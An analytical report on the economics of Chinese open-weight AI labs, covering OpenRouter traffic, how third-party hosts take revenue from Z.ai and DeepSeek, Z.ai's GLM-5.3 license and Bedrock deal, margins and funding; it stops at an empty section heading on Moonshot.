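Routing platforms handle only a small part of the money spent on AI models. Sacra estimates that OpenRouter was earning $140 million a year as of July. At a fee of roughly 5%, that implies customers were spending about $2.8 billion a year through it, less than 3% of what OpenAI and Anthropic were earning at the time by Rhodium Group's count. OpenRouter was growing at 29% a month, so the amount may be considerably larger now, but it would have to grow many times over to represent the whole market.

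The people who use these platforms are also not typical of paying AI customers. Routers are most useful to developers who compare models and switch often, many of whom want a lower price. A company content with Claude has little reason to pay a router's fee. OpenRouter's figures therefore probably overstate Chinese models' share of all paid AI use.

Promotions and releases can also move the weekly ranking. A free offer adds tokens to a model's total without adding revenue, and developers rush to test new models they may not keep using. Traffic to MiniMax's M3.1 Flash, released in October, rose 461% in one week of November. Tunguz found that traffic on OpenRouter tends to stay above its earlier level after such surges, which suggests that some of the testing turns into regular use.

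OpenRouter's data also leaves out the labs' own APIs and consumer apps, as well as sales through cloud platforms, which hides a great deal of American revenue. But it leaves out models that companies run on their own servers too, and almost all of that traffic goes to open-weight models.

Nathan Lambert, a researcher who tracks open-weight models in the newsletter Interconnects AI, calls the available measurements "incredibly imprecise". In *How big is the open model economy today?* (Lambert, 2026), he relies mainly on OpenRouter and three startups that host open-weight models, Baseten, Fireworks and Together AI. Amazon and Microsoft probably host a lot of this traffic too, but Lambert has not seen either break down usage by model type.

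Most open-weight traffic appears to bypass routers, judging by the startups' own numbers. Fireworks announced in early November that it was serving more than 40 trillion tokens a day on models its customers had customized. That is over 280 trillion a week, which exceeds OpenRouter's weekly record, and it covers only part of Fireworks' business. Lambert expects the company's total to be well above 100 trillion a day.

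These are marketing figures announced at a company conference, so they should be checked against revenue. If the 40 trillion tokens a day brought in all of Fireworks' $1 billion in annualized revenue, customers would be paying about 7 cents per million tokens. At 100 trillion a day, they would be paying less than 3 cents. Z.ai launched GLM-5.3-Flash, one of the cheaper Chinese models, at 15 cents per million input tokens and 50 cents per million output tokens. Either Fireworks' revenue has grown well past $1 billion, or its count includes many very cheap tokens, such as repeated input that hosts process at a steep discount. In the second case, its token count is an even weaker guide to revenue than OpenRouter's.

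### Business adoption outside the platforms

Payment records are less encouraging for open-weight models. Ramp, an expense-management company, tracks its business customers' spending on AI. In July, 6.1% of those that spent anything on AI paid a model-serving platform, the kind of company that sells access to open-weight and Chinese models, up from 4.5% in January. By comparison, 43.5% paid Anthropic and 39.7% paid OpenAI, and both shares were still rising. Ramp's lead economist, Ara Kharazian, concluded that the growth of open models had not yet reduced spending on either company, Fortune reported in August.

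Ramp's measure is the number of paying customers, so a startup that spends $50 counts as much as a company that spends $5 million. It also misses companies that run a downloaded model on machines they already rent, because the bill doesn't identify the model. Some of these companies are large. Thomson Reuters said in August that a model it had built in-house from Alibaba's Qwen would take over document-review work it had been sending to Claude. The legal software company Harvey, which used to customize closed models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, built its new model on Kimi K3.

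The best-documented cases come from a November report by the chairmen of the House Homeland Security and China Select Committees (2026). The chairmen want to keep Chinese models out of federal contract work, so they have a reason to stress how far the models have spread. But their account of Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere draws largely on documents and briefings from the companies themselves.

One of Airbnb's customized versions of Qwen powers an assistant that handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and another summarizes roughly 250,000 support cases and calls a day. Airbnb and DoorDash both told the committees that they had no commercial agreement with any Chinese developer and had paid none of them, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026). Airbnb's daily use of Qwen therefore brings Alibaba no revenue, and it might not appear in routing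 platforms' data or payment records.

Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor, built its Composer 2 model on a base model from Moonshot. Customers had no way of knowing this until an outside developer identified the base model. A survey of which models they pay for would record only Cursor, even though they use Moonshot's work whenever they use Composer 2.

The chairmen also report that Chinese models made up 41% of downloads on the leading public repository over the previous year (Bot Mutiny, *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says*, 2026). Downloads are weaker evidence than Airbnb's figures because a developer may use a downloaded model once or for years.

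DoorDash's answers show that a company can use many Chinese models without spending much on them. It had deployed 25 families of Chinese models in what it called a non-trivial way, which meant at least $5,000 in computing and serving costs for each. The minimum total is $125,000, none of which went to the developers. One of the models is part of a larger system and could take up to six months to replace. DoorDash said it could drop most of the others almost immediately, so their developers would have little leverage to charge for the next version.

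## Z.ai: what happened after GLM-5.3 was released

In August 2026, Z.ai released GLM-5.3 and a smaller, cheaper model called GLM-5.3 Flash. It published Flash under the permissive MIT license, but released the larger model under its own license, which requires the biggest cloud companies to seek its approval first. What happened to Flash is the clearest example so far of how fast other companies that host a model can take traffic from the lab that made it.

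### Flash's first twenty days

Developers adopted Flash before they knew who had made it. Z.ai first offered it as Ox Alpha on OpenRouter and other platforms, and confirmed the model was its own the week it published the weights, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. Flash has 320 billion parameters but uses only 18 billion per token, which keeps it cheap to run. The hosting company Featherless cites tests by the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis in which Flash matched Claude Opus 4.8 on a general index of ability and cost $0.09 per task, compared with $2.03 for Opus 4.8.

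On August 26 Z.ai listed Flash on OpenRouter at half price and published the weights. Other hosts began selling access within hours. In their October 6 report, *How do Chinese AI companies make money?*, Cheryl Wu and Anson Ho of the research institute Epoch AI counted 12 competitors a day after the release and 26 by September 15, eight of which charged less than Z.ai. 张 relays their figures in *国内“AI六小龙”营收合计仅为OpenAI+Anthropic的10%？*. Between August 26 and September 15, Z.ai's share of Flash's tokens on OpenRouter fell from 88% to 22%, while total use of the model rose 17%.

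The table sets Flash's total daily use at the start to 100.

| Flash tokens per day on OpenRouter | Start | September 15 |
|---|---|---|
| Z.ai | 88 | 26 |
| Other hosts | 12 | 91 |
| **Total** | **100** | **117** |

Z.ai's own volume therefore fell by about 71%, which agrees with the 70% that Wu and Ho report. The other hosts gained 79 and Z.ai lost 62, so nearly four-fifths of their gain was traffic that Z.ai had been serving. There was little sign in the first three weeks that more hosts brought in more users, but usage grew later. Chu reports that Flash handled 12.2 trillion tokens in the week to October 11, and *中国大模型，不想只卖API了* (李, 2026) gives about 15 trillion for a week at the start of November. Flash ranked second on OpenRouter both times.

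Part of the fall in Z.ai's share probably came from the end of its half-price promotion rather than from competition by cheaper hosts. According to Featherless, the promotion ended on September 9, so Z.ai's price doubled six days before the end of the count. The starting share of 88% was also measured when Z.ai had hardly any competitors. Its 22% is still a large share for one of more than two dozen sellers, since an equal split would have given it less than 4%. Many customers evidently preferred to buy from the company that made the model, or had no reason to look elsewhere.

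### How a host can charge less than the lab

If a company's software agent reads 1 billion tokens and writes 100 million in a month, Z.ai would charge $200 ($150 for input and $50 for output) at Flash's launch price, which Fortune gives as $0.15 per million input tokens and $0.50 per million output tokens. Inceptron, a host with servers in Europe, would charge $195 at the prices OpenRouter has listed for it, $0.15 and $0.45.

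The savings from switching to Inceptron depend on whether $200 was Z.ai's promotional price or its full price, which is unclear. If it was the promotional price, the same work cost $400 from September 10, about twice what Inceptron charged. If it was the full price, the work cost $100 during the promotion, and Inceptron became slightly cheaper only when the promotion ended. Hosts also change their prices, and OpenRouter has also shown Inceptron's output price as $0.69, which would make its bill $219.

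A host can charge less than Z.ai because it has no training costs to recover. Z.ai's gross margin on API sales averaged 24.6% in the first half of 2026. At that margin, the $200 job costs Z.ai $151 in computing and leaves $49 for research, training the next model and running the company. A host with the same computing costs could charge $170 and keep $19, which may be enough for a business that only rents out models. Z.ai could match that price and keep $19, about 60% less than before, or hold its price and risk losing the customer and the whole $49.

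The cost of serving Flash may differ from this average, and it varies between hosts. A host with newer chips or busier machines can serve it for even less. The Bamboo Works' *Where China's AI models really make money* adds that subsidized supply and competition from cloud vendors have pushed down prices for hosted models, so a lab may be competing with companies that don't need to profit from inference.

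Changing hosts takes very little work. Alderson's *GLM 5.2 and the coming AI margin collapse (part 1)* points out that Z.ai and Fireworks both accept requests in the formats that OpenAI and Anthropic use. A developer switches by entering the new host's web address, an access key and the model's name. Alderson presents this as a threat to the American labs, because their customers can easily move to GLM. But moving from Z.ai to Fireworks is just as easy, and safer, because the model stays the same and the developer has less to retest.

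On a routing platform, the customer doesn't even have to change the API address to switch hosts. If they have told OpenRouter to favor the cheapest host, a price cut of a few cents can redirect all their requests. Large companies can buy similar software that sends each piece of work to the cheapest acceptable model, according to Sacra's *Chinese models drive OpenRouter growth*. Wu and Ho also found, beyond Flash, that when a lab charges more than the cheapest host of its model, the lab's own API serves a much smaller share of the tokens.

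Price can't be the only reason customers left Z.ai, since 18 of its 26 competitors charged as much as it did or more. Speed is another. According to Featherless, Artificial Analysis measured Flash at about 50 output tokens per second, which is average for models of its class. A 10,000-token answer takes more than three minutes at that rate. A host that runs the model twice as fast saves a waiting programmer more than a minute and a half per answer, which can easily be worth a few extra cents. Reliability matters too, since a lab with overloaded servers loses requests to other hosts whatever it charges.

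Some customers also have to keep their data in a particular region. OpenRouter offers business customers a service that sends requests only to hosts in the European Union and a few neighboring countries, and its page for Flash listed Inceptron as the only such host. Customers that needed this service could not choose Z.ai, so Inceptron could charge them $0.69 for output and still be the cheapest host available.

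Losing Flash's traffic may have hurt Z.ai less than the percentages suggest. Its June model, GLM-5.2, sold for $1.40 per million input tokens and $4.40 per million output tokens, according to *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost*. That is about nine times Flash's launch price. GLM-5.2 is larger and costs more to run, but a lab short of chips might well prefer to use them for its expensive models and let others serve the cheap one.

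### The license for the larger model

Z.ai announced the larger GLM-5.3 on August 14. Its improvement came from further training of the same base model used for GLM-5.2, which has about 700 billion parameters, according to eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* (2026). It had become better at finding security flaws in software, among other tasks. Z.ai said it would hold back the weights for two weeks to finish safety evaluations and security hardening.

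The license that came with the weights is nearly as permissive as the MIT license. noze's *GLM-5.3* describes an explicit right to run, deploy and fine-tune the model and to build others from it, with one added condition. The condition applies to a company that meets two tests:

- It runs a "Model as a Service" business, meaning that it gives third parties access to inference or fine-tuning and lets them exercise meaningful control over the inputs, parameters or training data.
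- It and its affiliates together have had revenue above $10 billion in any twelve consecutive months.

Such a company must pass a security review by Z.ai before using the model commercially. Z.ai decides what the review covers and how to carry it out.

Amazon, Microsoft, Google, Alibaba and Tencent are far above the threshold, and because affiliates count toward it, none of them can avoid it by hosting the model through a small subsidiary. Fireworks, with annualized revenue of a little over $1 billion, is far below it, as are startups like those that offered Flash within a day. If Z.ai had released Flash under this license, most of the hosts that took its traffic could probably have done the same.

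The condition also excludes some products that let end users use the model inside a finished application. On November 12, ByteDance's office assistant Doubao Work added GLM-5.3 to the models its users can choose from, according to 凤凰网科技's *狂降95%成本！美国大厂疯狂“白嫖”中国AI，背后真相却让人心酸* (2026). ByteDance is well above the revenue threshold, but a product like this may be excluded and so need no review.

Z.ai says the review is for security, and the model's abilities give that reason some support. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* page ranks GLM-5.3 first among open-weight models in cybersecurity, at the level the best closed models had reached six or seven months earlier. A big cloud could offer the model to a very large number of customers at once. A review could check that the cloud watches for misuse and can cut off a customer who is using the model to break into computers. Z.ai also delayed the release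 for its own tests while rivals were bringing out new models every few weeks, which it would not have needed to do if it cared only about its bargaining position.

As a safety measure, though, the review is easy to avoid, because an attacker can download the weights or rent the model from a small host that Z.ai never examined. The danger from a hacker with GLM-5.3 doesn't depend on the revenue of the host's parent company, and the companies above $10 billion need review least because they probably have the largest security teams in the industry. Z.ai may have set the threshold high to spare small companies the paperwork and to avoid having to review dozens of hosts.

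Those hosts also have the most money to share. A cloud can't start selling GLM-5.3 until Z.ai is satisfied, and Z.ai alone decides what will satisfy it. That gives the cloud a good reason to agree to other terms, including payment. In late July, Goldman Sachs said Chinese labs could charge cloud platforms for hosting their open-weight models (Dina, 2026, *China's open AI models may start charging, Goldman says*). Moonshot had just released Kimi K3 under a license that openly requires a commercial agreement from hosts above a much lower threshold.

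On balance, the safety reason better explains the two-week delay, and leverage better explains the $10 billion threshold. Z.ai could have had both in mind. A cloud provider's lawyers and customers may find the review easier to accept than a demand for money.

### The listing on Amazon Bedrock

On October 5, Amazon added GLM-5.3 to Bedrock, its cloud service for using AI models. The South China Morning Post cited a report by the Chinese outlet STAR Market Daily that Amazon would pay Z.ai a share of the revenue based on usage. Z.ai has also signed revenue-share agreements with several other large cloud providers in China and abroad, according to 张, but it has not disclosed the percentages.

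Amazon had offered GLM-5 on Bedrock since March (AWS, *Minimax M2.5 and GLM 5 models now available on Amazon Bedrock*, 2026), and the AWS documentation for the model links to Z.ai's public license. Z.ai released both the earlier GLM-4.5 and the later GLM-5.2 under the MIT license. If GLM-5 had the same license, Amazon could sell access to it without owing Z.ai anything. Seven months later, Amazon reportedly agreed to pay Z.ai under a license that required Z.ai's approval.

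This fits the view that the license gave Z.ai leverage, but one case can't prove it. GLM-5.3 was a stronger model than GLM-5, and Amazon may have wanted Z.ai's help running it efficiently, or early access to the next model. The two companies may also have had a private agreement about GLM-5.

Even a modest share of Bedrock sales would be valuable to Z.ai because it earns so little on direct sales. When a customer spends $100 on Z.ai's own API, about $75 goes to computing and $25 is left. If the customer spends the $100 on Bedrock instead, Amazon pays for the computing, and a 25% share would leave Z.ai with the same $25. With a 10% share, Amazon would have to sell $250 worth of access for Z.ai to earn $25. Z.ai would also need no chips of its own to serve these customers, which is an advantage for a Chinese company under American export controls.

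However, Z.ai would report less revenue if it recorded only its share of Bedrock sales. If a customer moved from Z.ai to Bedrock, Z.ai's revenue from that customer would fall from $100 to $25, but its gross profit would stay the same. If revenue shares become a large part of the labs' business, comparing their ARR with Anthropic's will understate how well they are doing.

### How revenue grew despite the hosts

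Z.ai's ARR rose more than twentyfold, from $74 million in January to $1.6 billion in August. Nearly all of that growth came before the Flash episode began in the last week of August, so we can't use the August figure to measure how much revenue the lost traffic cost Z.ai. 张 gives Z.ai's ARR as $1.8 billion as of September, and China Money Network's *Chinese AI Models Lag Behind U.S. Rivals in Revenue* (2026) gives the same figure. If that figure is for a later month, Z.ai kept growing while it lost most of Flash's traffic on OpenRouter, but it may be a different calculation of August's ARR.

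But other companies had been hosting Z.ai's models long before Flash. Amazon was selling GLM-5 in March, and Fireworks was serving GLM-5.2 in the summer. The cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase made GLM-5.2 one of two default models for all its engineers and cut its AI spending nearly in half. According to 凤凰网科技, Coinbase runs the models on its own servers, so Z.ai earns nothing from this use. Even with its models running on other companies' servers, Z.ai's revenue grew twentyfold.

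Z.ai's accounts for the first half of 2026 support the ARR figures. 李 reports revenue of 954 million yuan, five times as much as a year earlier, with 825 million yuan (about $123 million) from the API business. If API revenue had risen at a steady rate from January's level to August's, it would have grown by 55% a month and totaled about $145 million over the half year. The reported $123 million is close enough to make the August figure believable, and growth was probably somewhat faster toward the end.

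The growth came from higher usage. By the end of August, customers were using more than 40 times as many tokens on Z.ai's platform as at the start of the year. ARR rose only about 22-fold, so revenue per token must have fallen by nearly half, even though Z.ai raised its API prices three times in 2026. One likely reason is that Z.ai discounts repeated input, which makes up much of what agents send. For GLM-5.2, it charged $0.26 per million tokens of repeated input, compared with $1.40 for new input.

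Coding brought in many of these customers. KrASIA calls it central to Z.ai's transformation from an academic company that served governments and large firms. Z.ai charges by the token but also sells monthly coding subscriptions, which cost between $12.60 and $112 when GLM-5.2 came out. A programmer who has already paid for the month saves nothing by sending the next request to a cheaper host. Subscriptions therefore protect Z.ai from the kind of switching that took customers from its Flash service, although heavy users lower its revenue per token.

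Flash was too cheap for the lost traffic to make much difference to Z.ai's revenue. If it still handled 15 trillion tokens a week on OpenRouter, at the launch price and with the earlier example's mix of input and output, customers would spend about $142 million a year on it. Z.ai would receive $31 million for its 22% of the tokens, and other hosts would receive $111 million, equal to 7% of Z.ai's August ARR. If the launch price was half the normal price, that figure could be as high as 14%. These estimates exclude usage outside OpenRouter, so the total revenue lost to other hosts is larger. But a lab can lose most of its cheapest model's traffic to other hosts and still grow quickly if it keeps enough customers for its expensive models.

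Whether Z.ai can keep those customers at its current prices is less certain. Wang Jingyu, a researcher at Tsinghua University, told Li that GLM's growth at higher prices shows that companies pay for a model that gets the work done. But Wang warned that rising use after a price increase doesn't prove pricing power, which will be tested when competition is stronger and computing power is easier to get. While chips are scarce, other hosts can't expand quickly either, and this may have protected Z.ai as much as the quality of its models did.

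### Margins and the on-premises business

Two years ago Z.ai had a different business, installing and adapting models on customers' own premises, mostly for government agencies, state-owned companies and banks. In Hangzhou, for example, it worked with a city investment group on models for public transport, flood control, and road and bridge maintenance. Such customers pay for installation and support, so free weights do little to reduce what Z.ai can charge them.

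This work provided 85% of Z.ai's revenue in the first half of 2025, at a gross margin of 59%, according to China Innovation Watch's *Zhipu and MiniMax burn $10 for every $1 in revenue* (2026). The table's first-half 2025 amounts are calculated from that share and the growth rate that 李 gives.

| Z.ai, million yuan | First half of 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| API and open platform | about 29 | 825 |
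| On-premises work | about 162 | 129 |
| **Revenue** | **about 191** | **954** |
| API gross margin | −0.4% | 24.6% |

On-premises revenue fell by about a fifth while API revenue rose almost thirtyfold. Z.ai chose to shrink the on-premises business because, according to its half-year report, the costs of delivering and maintaining such projects are hard to reduce, which limits the savings from growth. Each new on-premises customer needs engineers, whereas a new API customer mainly needs computing power. The margin on on-premises work was also falling. It averaged 48.8% in 2025, so it must have been well below 59% in the second half.

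Z.ai's API margin has improved but is still low. It was slightly below zero in the first half of 2025 and 18.9% for the full year, so most of the improvement came before the 2026 price increases. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic's margin on its closed model Opus 4.8 is 85%.

Z.ai also reports that its computing cost per token fell by about 80% from the beginning of 2026. This is hard to reconcile with its 24.6% margin. If revenue per token fell by half, the margin should have been far higher by August. Perhaps most of the savings came late in the half year, or the cost figure leaves out expenses such as idle machines. The second-half accounts should resolve this and will be the first to include the months after Flash.

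Z.ai's business grew when it moved to the API, but its margins fell. Its overall gross margin was about 50% in the first half of 2025. A year later it had dropped to about 28%, assuming on-premises work still had a 48.8% margin. The move nevertheless raised gross profit from about 95 million yuan to about 266 million.

That profit covered only a small part of Z.ai's other costs. The company lost 2.07 billion yuan in the first half of 2026, or a little over 2 yuan for every yuan of revenue, down from more than 10 a year earlier. If other costs stayed the same, Z.ai would need about $2.8 billion a year in API revenue to break even at a 24.6% margin, roughly 1.7 times its August ARR. At a 50% margin, it would need about $1.4 billion, less than its August ARR.

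## DeepSeek: high margins on a small part of the spending

Z.ai keeps about a quarter of its API revenue after paying for computing. DeepSeek keeps roughly four-fifths, although its prices are among the lowest of any leading lab. But on OpenRouter, nearly all the money customers spend on DeepSeek's models goes to other companies that host them.

### The 8% estimate

Wu and Ho of Epoch AI, who tracked the hosts of GLM-5.3 Flash, also estimate that DeepSeek receives about 8% of what customers spend on its models. Accounts of their report differ on whether this covers all spending on DeepSeek's models, as 张 writes, or only spending through OpenRouter, as the South China Morning Post writes. Neither account explains how Wu and Ho calculated the figure. They may have multiplied each host's tokens on OpenRouter by its price, which would be much harder to do for private contracts.

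DeepSeek's revenue suggests that the narrower reading is right. Sacra puts its annualized revenue at $1 billion in September. If that were 8% of all spending on DeepSeek's models, customers would be spending $12.5 billion a year on them, with $11.5 billion going to other hosts. Fireworks, one of the best-known hosts, earns a little over $1 billion from all the models it serves. DeepSeek must therefore receive well over 8% of the spending on its models, presumably because many customers buy directly from its own API.

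The estimate also came out seven weeks after DeepSeek raised its prices, which gave OpenRouter's customers a new reason to choose another host. But they had been leaving DeepSeek's own service long before that. SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeek Debrief 128 Days Later* found in 2025 that use of DeepSeek's R1 and V3 models on third-party hosts had grown nearly twentyfold since R1's release, while DeepSeek's own share of the tokens fell every month. DeepSeek was very cheap at the time, so price alone can't explain the shift. SemiAnalysis pointed to the trade-offs in serving a model, which also help to explain DeepSeek's margins.

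### How a cheap token makes a profit

The best figures for DeepSeek's margins come from a leak. The Information's *DeepSeek’s Revenue Reaches $70 Million as of July, Tenfold Jump from 2025* cites two people with knowledge of the company's finances. They gave a gross margin of 82.9% on the API and 44.6% for the whole company over the first seven months of 2026, according to 张 in *报道：DeepSeek前七个月营收4.75亿元、同比增长10倍，API毛利率达82.9%*. Huxiu and ifeng report figures from Rhodium Group of about 83% and 45%, but these are almost certainly the same numbers rounded, so they don't confirm the leak.

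Epoch AI's estimate of the API margin on DeepSeek's V4 models is somewhat lower, at 70% to 80%. Both figures are unusually high for China, where a UBS analyst put model companies' API margins at 20% to 40% in July, according to Yicai Global's *Chinese AI's Cost Advantage Keeps Growing, UBS Securities Says*.

In early 2025, DeepSeek suggested that such margins were possible when it published the cost of running its models for a day. Tech Buzz China's *DeepSeek’s Bet That Efficiency Can Compete With Scale* gives the cost as about $87,000 and the daily revenue as $562,000. DeepSeek called the result a 545% "cost-profit margin", which is profit divided by cost and equates to a gross margin of 84.5%. Advisor Perspectives' *DeepSeek’s ‘Theoretical’ Profit Margins Are Just That* (2025) warned that this profit was only potential, because the calculation assumed that DeepSeek charged for every token,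 including those used by people who paid nothing. The leaked API margin is almost the same, but it comes from paying customers.

A low price can be profitable if each machine produces enough tokens. Suppose a server costs $20 an hour. If it answers 10 users at once, at 100 tokens per second each, it produces 3.6 million tokens an hour at a cost of $5.56 per million. If it answers 500 users at once, at 20 tokens per second each, it produces 36 million tokens an hour at 56 cents per million. The lab could then charge $2 per million and keep 72% of it, but every user would wait five times as long for an answer. Customers who need faster answers might pay another host more for the same model.

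DeepSeek's models also need less computation because they use only a fraction of their parameters for each token. DeepSeek can reduce computation further by storing its work on input that a customer sends repeatedly. When a software agent sends the same 100,000 tokens of code and instructions 50 times, DeepSeek has to process most of them only once. It charges a thirtieth of the normal input price for the repeats and probably still makes money on them.

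张 gives another reason for the high margin, which is that DeepSeek uses more than 70% of its computing power for training. Most of its computing costs are therefore not counted in its gross margin, though this doesn't make a token any cheaper to produce.

The free chatbot is the most likely reason DeepSeek's overall margin is so much lower than its API margin, though none of the leaked figures explains the gap. DeepSeek had revenue of 475 million yuan at a 44.6% margin, so its direct costs were 263 million yuan. If all the revenue came from the API, serving those customers cost about 81 million yuan. The other 182 million yuan ($27 million) would then be the cost of the chatbot, which has about 130 million monthly users, or about 3 cents per user per month.

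OpenAI spent $3.9 billion a year on inference for free ChatGPT users, or about 38 cents per user per month. DeepSeek's models are cheap to run and its users may ask for less, but a gap this large suggests that DeepSeek may also count part of the cost of free use elsewhere, such as under research. Anthropic's company-wide margin of about 65% is also below the 85% API margin that Epoch AI estimates for Claude Opus 4.8.

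### What each lab keeps from $100

When customers spend $100 on DeepSeek's models through OpenRouter, DeepSeek receives about $8. At Epoch AI's estimated margin, it keeps $5.60 to $6.40 after paying for inference. When customers spend $100 on Claude Opus 4.8 directly with Anthropic, Anthropic keeps about $85.

Almost all of this difference comes from capture share, because DeepSeek would keep $70 to $80 of $100 spent on its own API. But the comparison doesn't account for DeepSeek's far lower price per token, which means a customer with a fixed amount of work would spend much less with DeepSeek.

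A job that needs 4 million output tokens would cost $100 on Claude Opus 5 and $15.84 on DeepSeek's V4 Pro at its peak rate, at the prices 张 gives. Anthropic would keep $85 of the $100 if Opus 5 has the same margin as Opus 4.8. DeepSeek would keep about $12.70 at an 80% margin if it ran the whole job itself, but about $1 if it received only 8% of the spending.

DeepSeek's low price accounts for most of the difference in dollars, cutting its gross profit from $85 to $12.70, or about a seventh of Anthropic's. Losing sales to other hosts causes a larger proportional drop, leaving DeepSeek with about a twelfth of that $12.70.

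### The August price rise

On August 17, DeepSeek raised its API prices and began charging different rates at busy and quiet times. The new prices in the table come from 凤凰网's *10倍级增速！曝DeepSeek前七个月收入4.75亿* (2026), and the old ones are calculated from the percentage increases it reports.

| V4 Flash, yuan per million tokens | Before August 17 | Peak | Off-peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated (cached) input | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
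| New input | 1.00 | 3.00 | 1.50 |
| Output | 2.00 | 9.00 | 4.50 |

The price of output from the larger V4 Pro rose from $0.87 per million tokens to $3.96 at peak times and $1.98 off-peak. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhou, 2026) treats prices like these as a sign of how a lab allocates scarce computing power. The lower off-peak price gives customers a reason to save less urgent work for hours when DeepSeek's machines would otherwise be idle. DeepSeek can then serve more tokens without buying more machines for its busiest hours.

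虎嗅网's *DeepSeek涨价背后* (2026) called the price increase a test of whether customers would stay with DeepSeek's own API. Enough seem to have stayed for annualized revenue to grow 2.2 times, from $450 million in July to $1 billion in September, according to Sacra's figures. But for a customer whose agent mostly resends old input, V4 Flash now costs about 1.7 times as much off-peak and 3.3 times as much at peak. Higher prices could therefore explain the whole increase in revenue, even if DeepSeek's own API served no more tokens.

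The July figure may also be too high. According to 凤凰网, The Information had already put annualized revenue at $400 million to $500 million in mid-July, which implies $33 million to $42 million a month. Two months at the lower rate would account for nearly all of the $70.7 million that DeepSeek earned between January and July, and two months at the higher rate would exceed it. Either sales rose very suddenly or the annualized figure was based on an unusually good few weeks. In the second case, revenue grew even faster between July and September than Sacra's figures suggest.

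Higher prices also make it easier for other hosts to compete. If V4 Flash had the same margin as the rest of the API before August, a typical million tokens of agent traffic cost DeepSeek about 0.04 yuan to serve. A host that spent three times as much could still charge half of DeepSeek's new peak price and keep about 70% as gross profit. Z.ai's rivals have much less room to cut prices, unless their costs are well below Z.ai's.

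### If DeepSeek served every token

OpenRouter's customers used 41 trillion tokens of DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash in the week of October 5 to 11, according to Chu. At that rate, they would use about 2,130 trillion tokens a year. The revenue DeepSeek could earn from them depends on how many are output and how many are repeated input.

*Who's winning the AI race?*, an anonymous website that estimates the labs' revenue on OpenRouter, assumes that 1.5% of tokens are output. Tunguz uses 10% when comparing prices. The table uses both figures and assumes that V4.1 Flash costs the same as V4 Flash did after August 17. The first two rows also assume that 80% of the input is repeated.

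| Mix of tokens | Peak price per million | Annual revenue at peak prices | Annual revenue at off-peak prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5% output, most input repeated | $0.12 | $0.26 billion | $0.13 billion |
| 10% output, most input repeated | $0.23 | $0.48 billion | $0.24 billion |
| 10% output, no input repeated | $0.54 | $1.14 billion | $0.57 billion |

The first row is probably the most realistic. Requests on OpenRouter average about 29,000 tokens, and an agent that reads that much often writes only a few hundred in reply. The last row is an upper limit, since it assumes every customer pays the peak rate and gets no discount for repeated input.

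The upper limit is only 1.8% of Anthropic's $65 billion ARR. If DeepSeek already receives 8% of that limit, serving every token itself would add $1.05 billion a year. The two American companies would then earn 8.9 times as much as the seven Chinese ones, compared with 9.8 times in Rhodium Group's count. Some customers would leave if DeepSeek were the only seller, because they now pay less elsewhere or can't use servers in China.

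The lost sales matter more for DeepSeek itself. An extra $1.05 billion would double its September revenue, and the more realistic estimate in the first row would still increase it by up to about a quarter.

Higher prices on this traffic wouldn't close the gap either. To earn $65 billion a year from 41 trillion tokens a week, DeepSeek would have to charge about $30 per million tokens, more than Anthropic charges for output from Claude Opus 5.

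DeepSeek's traffic has grown a lot since that week. Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Ranks First in Call Volume on OpenRouter* reports that a new version, V4.1-Flash-1017, handled 33.6 trillion tokens in the week to October 25. Liu counted 100 trillion for the same model in the week to November 29. At the November rate and the same peak prices, the model would bring in $0.6 billion to $2.8 billion a year if DeepSeek served every token. The higher figure is 2.8 times DeepSeek's annualized revenue in September but less than 3% of what OpenAI and Anthropic were earning in the summer.

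### New investors and a planned listing

DeepSeek paid for its early work with money from Liang Wenfeng's hedge fund. In June 2026 it completed its first outside funding round, raising about 50 billion yuan ($7.4 billion). It began seeking the same amount again almost immediately, this time at a valuation of about $74 billion.

DeepSeek needs the money mainly for computing. In the first seven months of 2026, it spent about 11 billion yuan renting servers and buying chips and other equipment, compared with 1.2 billion in all of 2025. At that rate, one 50-billion-yuan round would last a little over two and a half years. DeepSeek's net loss over the same seven months was only 715 million yuan, probably because companies spread the cost of equipment they buy over several years in their accounts.

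DeepSeek's sales can't yet pay for its infrastructure spending. With annual revenue of $1 billion and a 44.6% margin, its gross profit would be about 3 billion yuan a year, or 16% of what it now spends on infrastructure. If it earned the API margin on all of its revenue, gross profit would still cover only 30% of that spending.

DeepSeek has also hired banks to prepare for a stock market listing in Shanghai in 2027. China Money Network names CITIC Securities as one of the advisers and the STAR Market, Shanghai's exchange for technology companies, as the likely venue. In September DeepSeek was preparing to appoint its first chief financial officer, Yan Wentao, a partner at the venture capital arm of the investment firm Hillhouse.

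### No reported share of other hosts' sales

DeepSeek could also earn more by charging the companies that host its models, but R1's MIT license gives it no right to payment. If its newer models have similar terms, hosts can keep selling access to them without DeepSeek's agreement, whatever it charges on its own API.

Neither the South China Morning Post article nor 张's account of Epoch AI's report mentions a revenue share or a paid license between DeepSeek and a cloud company. News coverage often groups DeepSeek with labs that are seeking such deals. The Post introduces DeepSeek and Moonshot together as companies that lose sales to other hosts, and later says that Chinese developers are experimenting with licenses and partnerships to recover revenue, but the deals it describes involve only Moonshot and Z.ai. 张's account names the same two labs when it discusses license fees. DeepSeek could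 have a private agreement, but its reported revenue and margins don't suggest one.

About $92 of every $100 that OpenRouter's customers spend on DeepSeek's models goes to other hosts. If those hosts paid DeepSeek 10% of that, it would receive $9.20 with no inference costs, more than the roughly $6 it keeps from serving its own customers on OpenRouter. To demand that payment, DeepSeek would probably have to release its next model under a stricter license, and the model would have to be good enough that hosts couldn't keep offering the old one instead.

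## Moonshot AI: the Kimi K3 license and the cloud deals

DeepSeek would have to put new terms in its next license to collect money from other hosts. Moonshot AI added such terms to the Kimi K3 license in July 2026. Any sizable company that wants to sell access to K3 must first sign an agreement with Moonshot. By late August, Moonshot was asking the three big American clouds for up to 30% of what they would earn from the model.

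### Eleven days as the only seller

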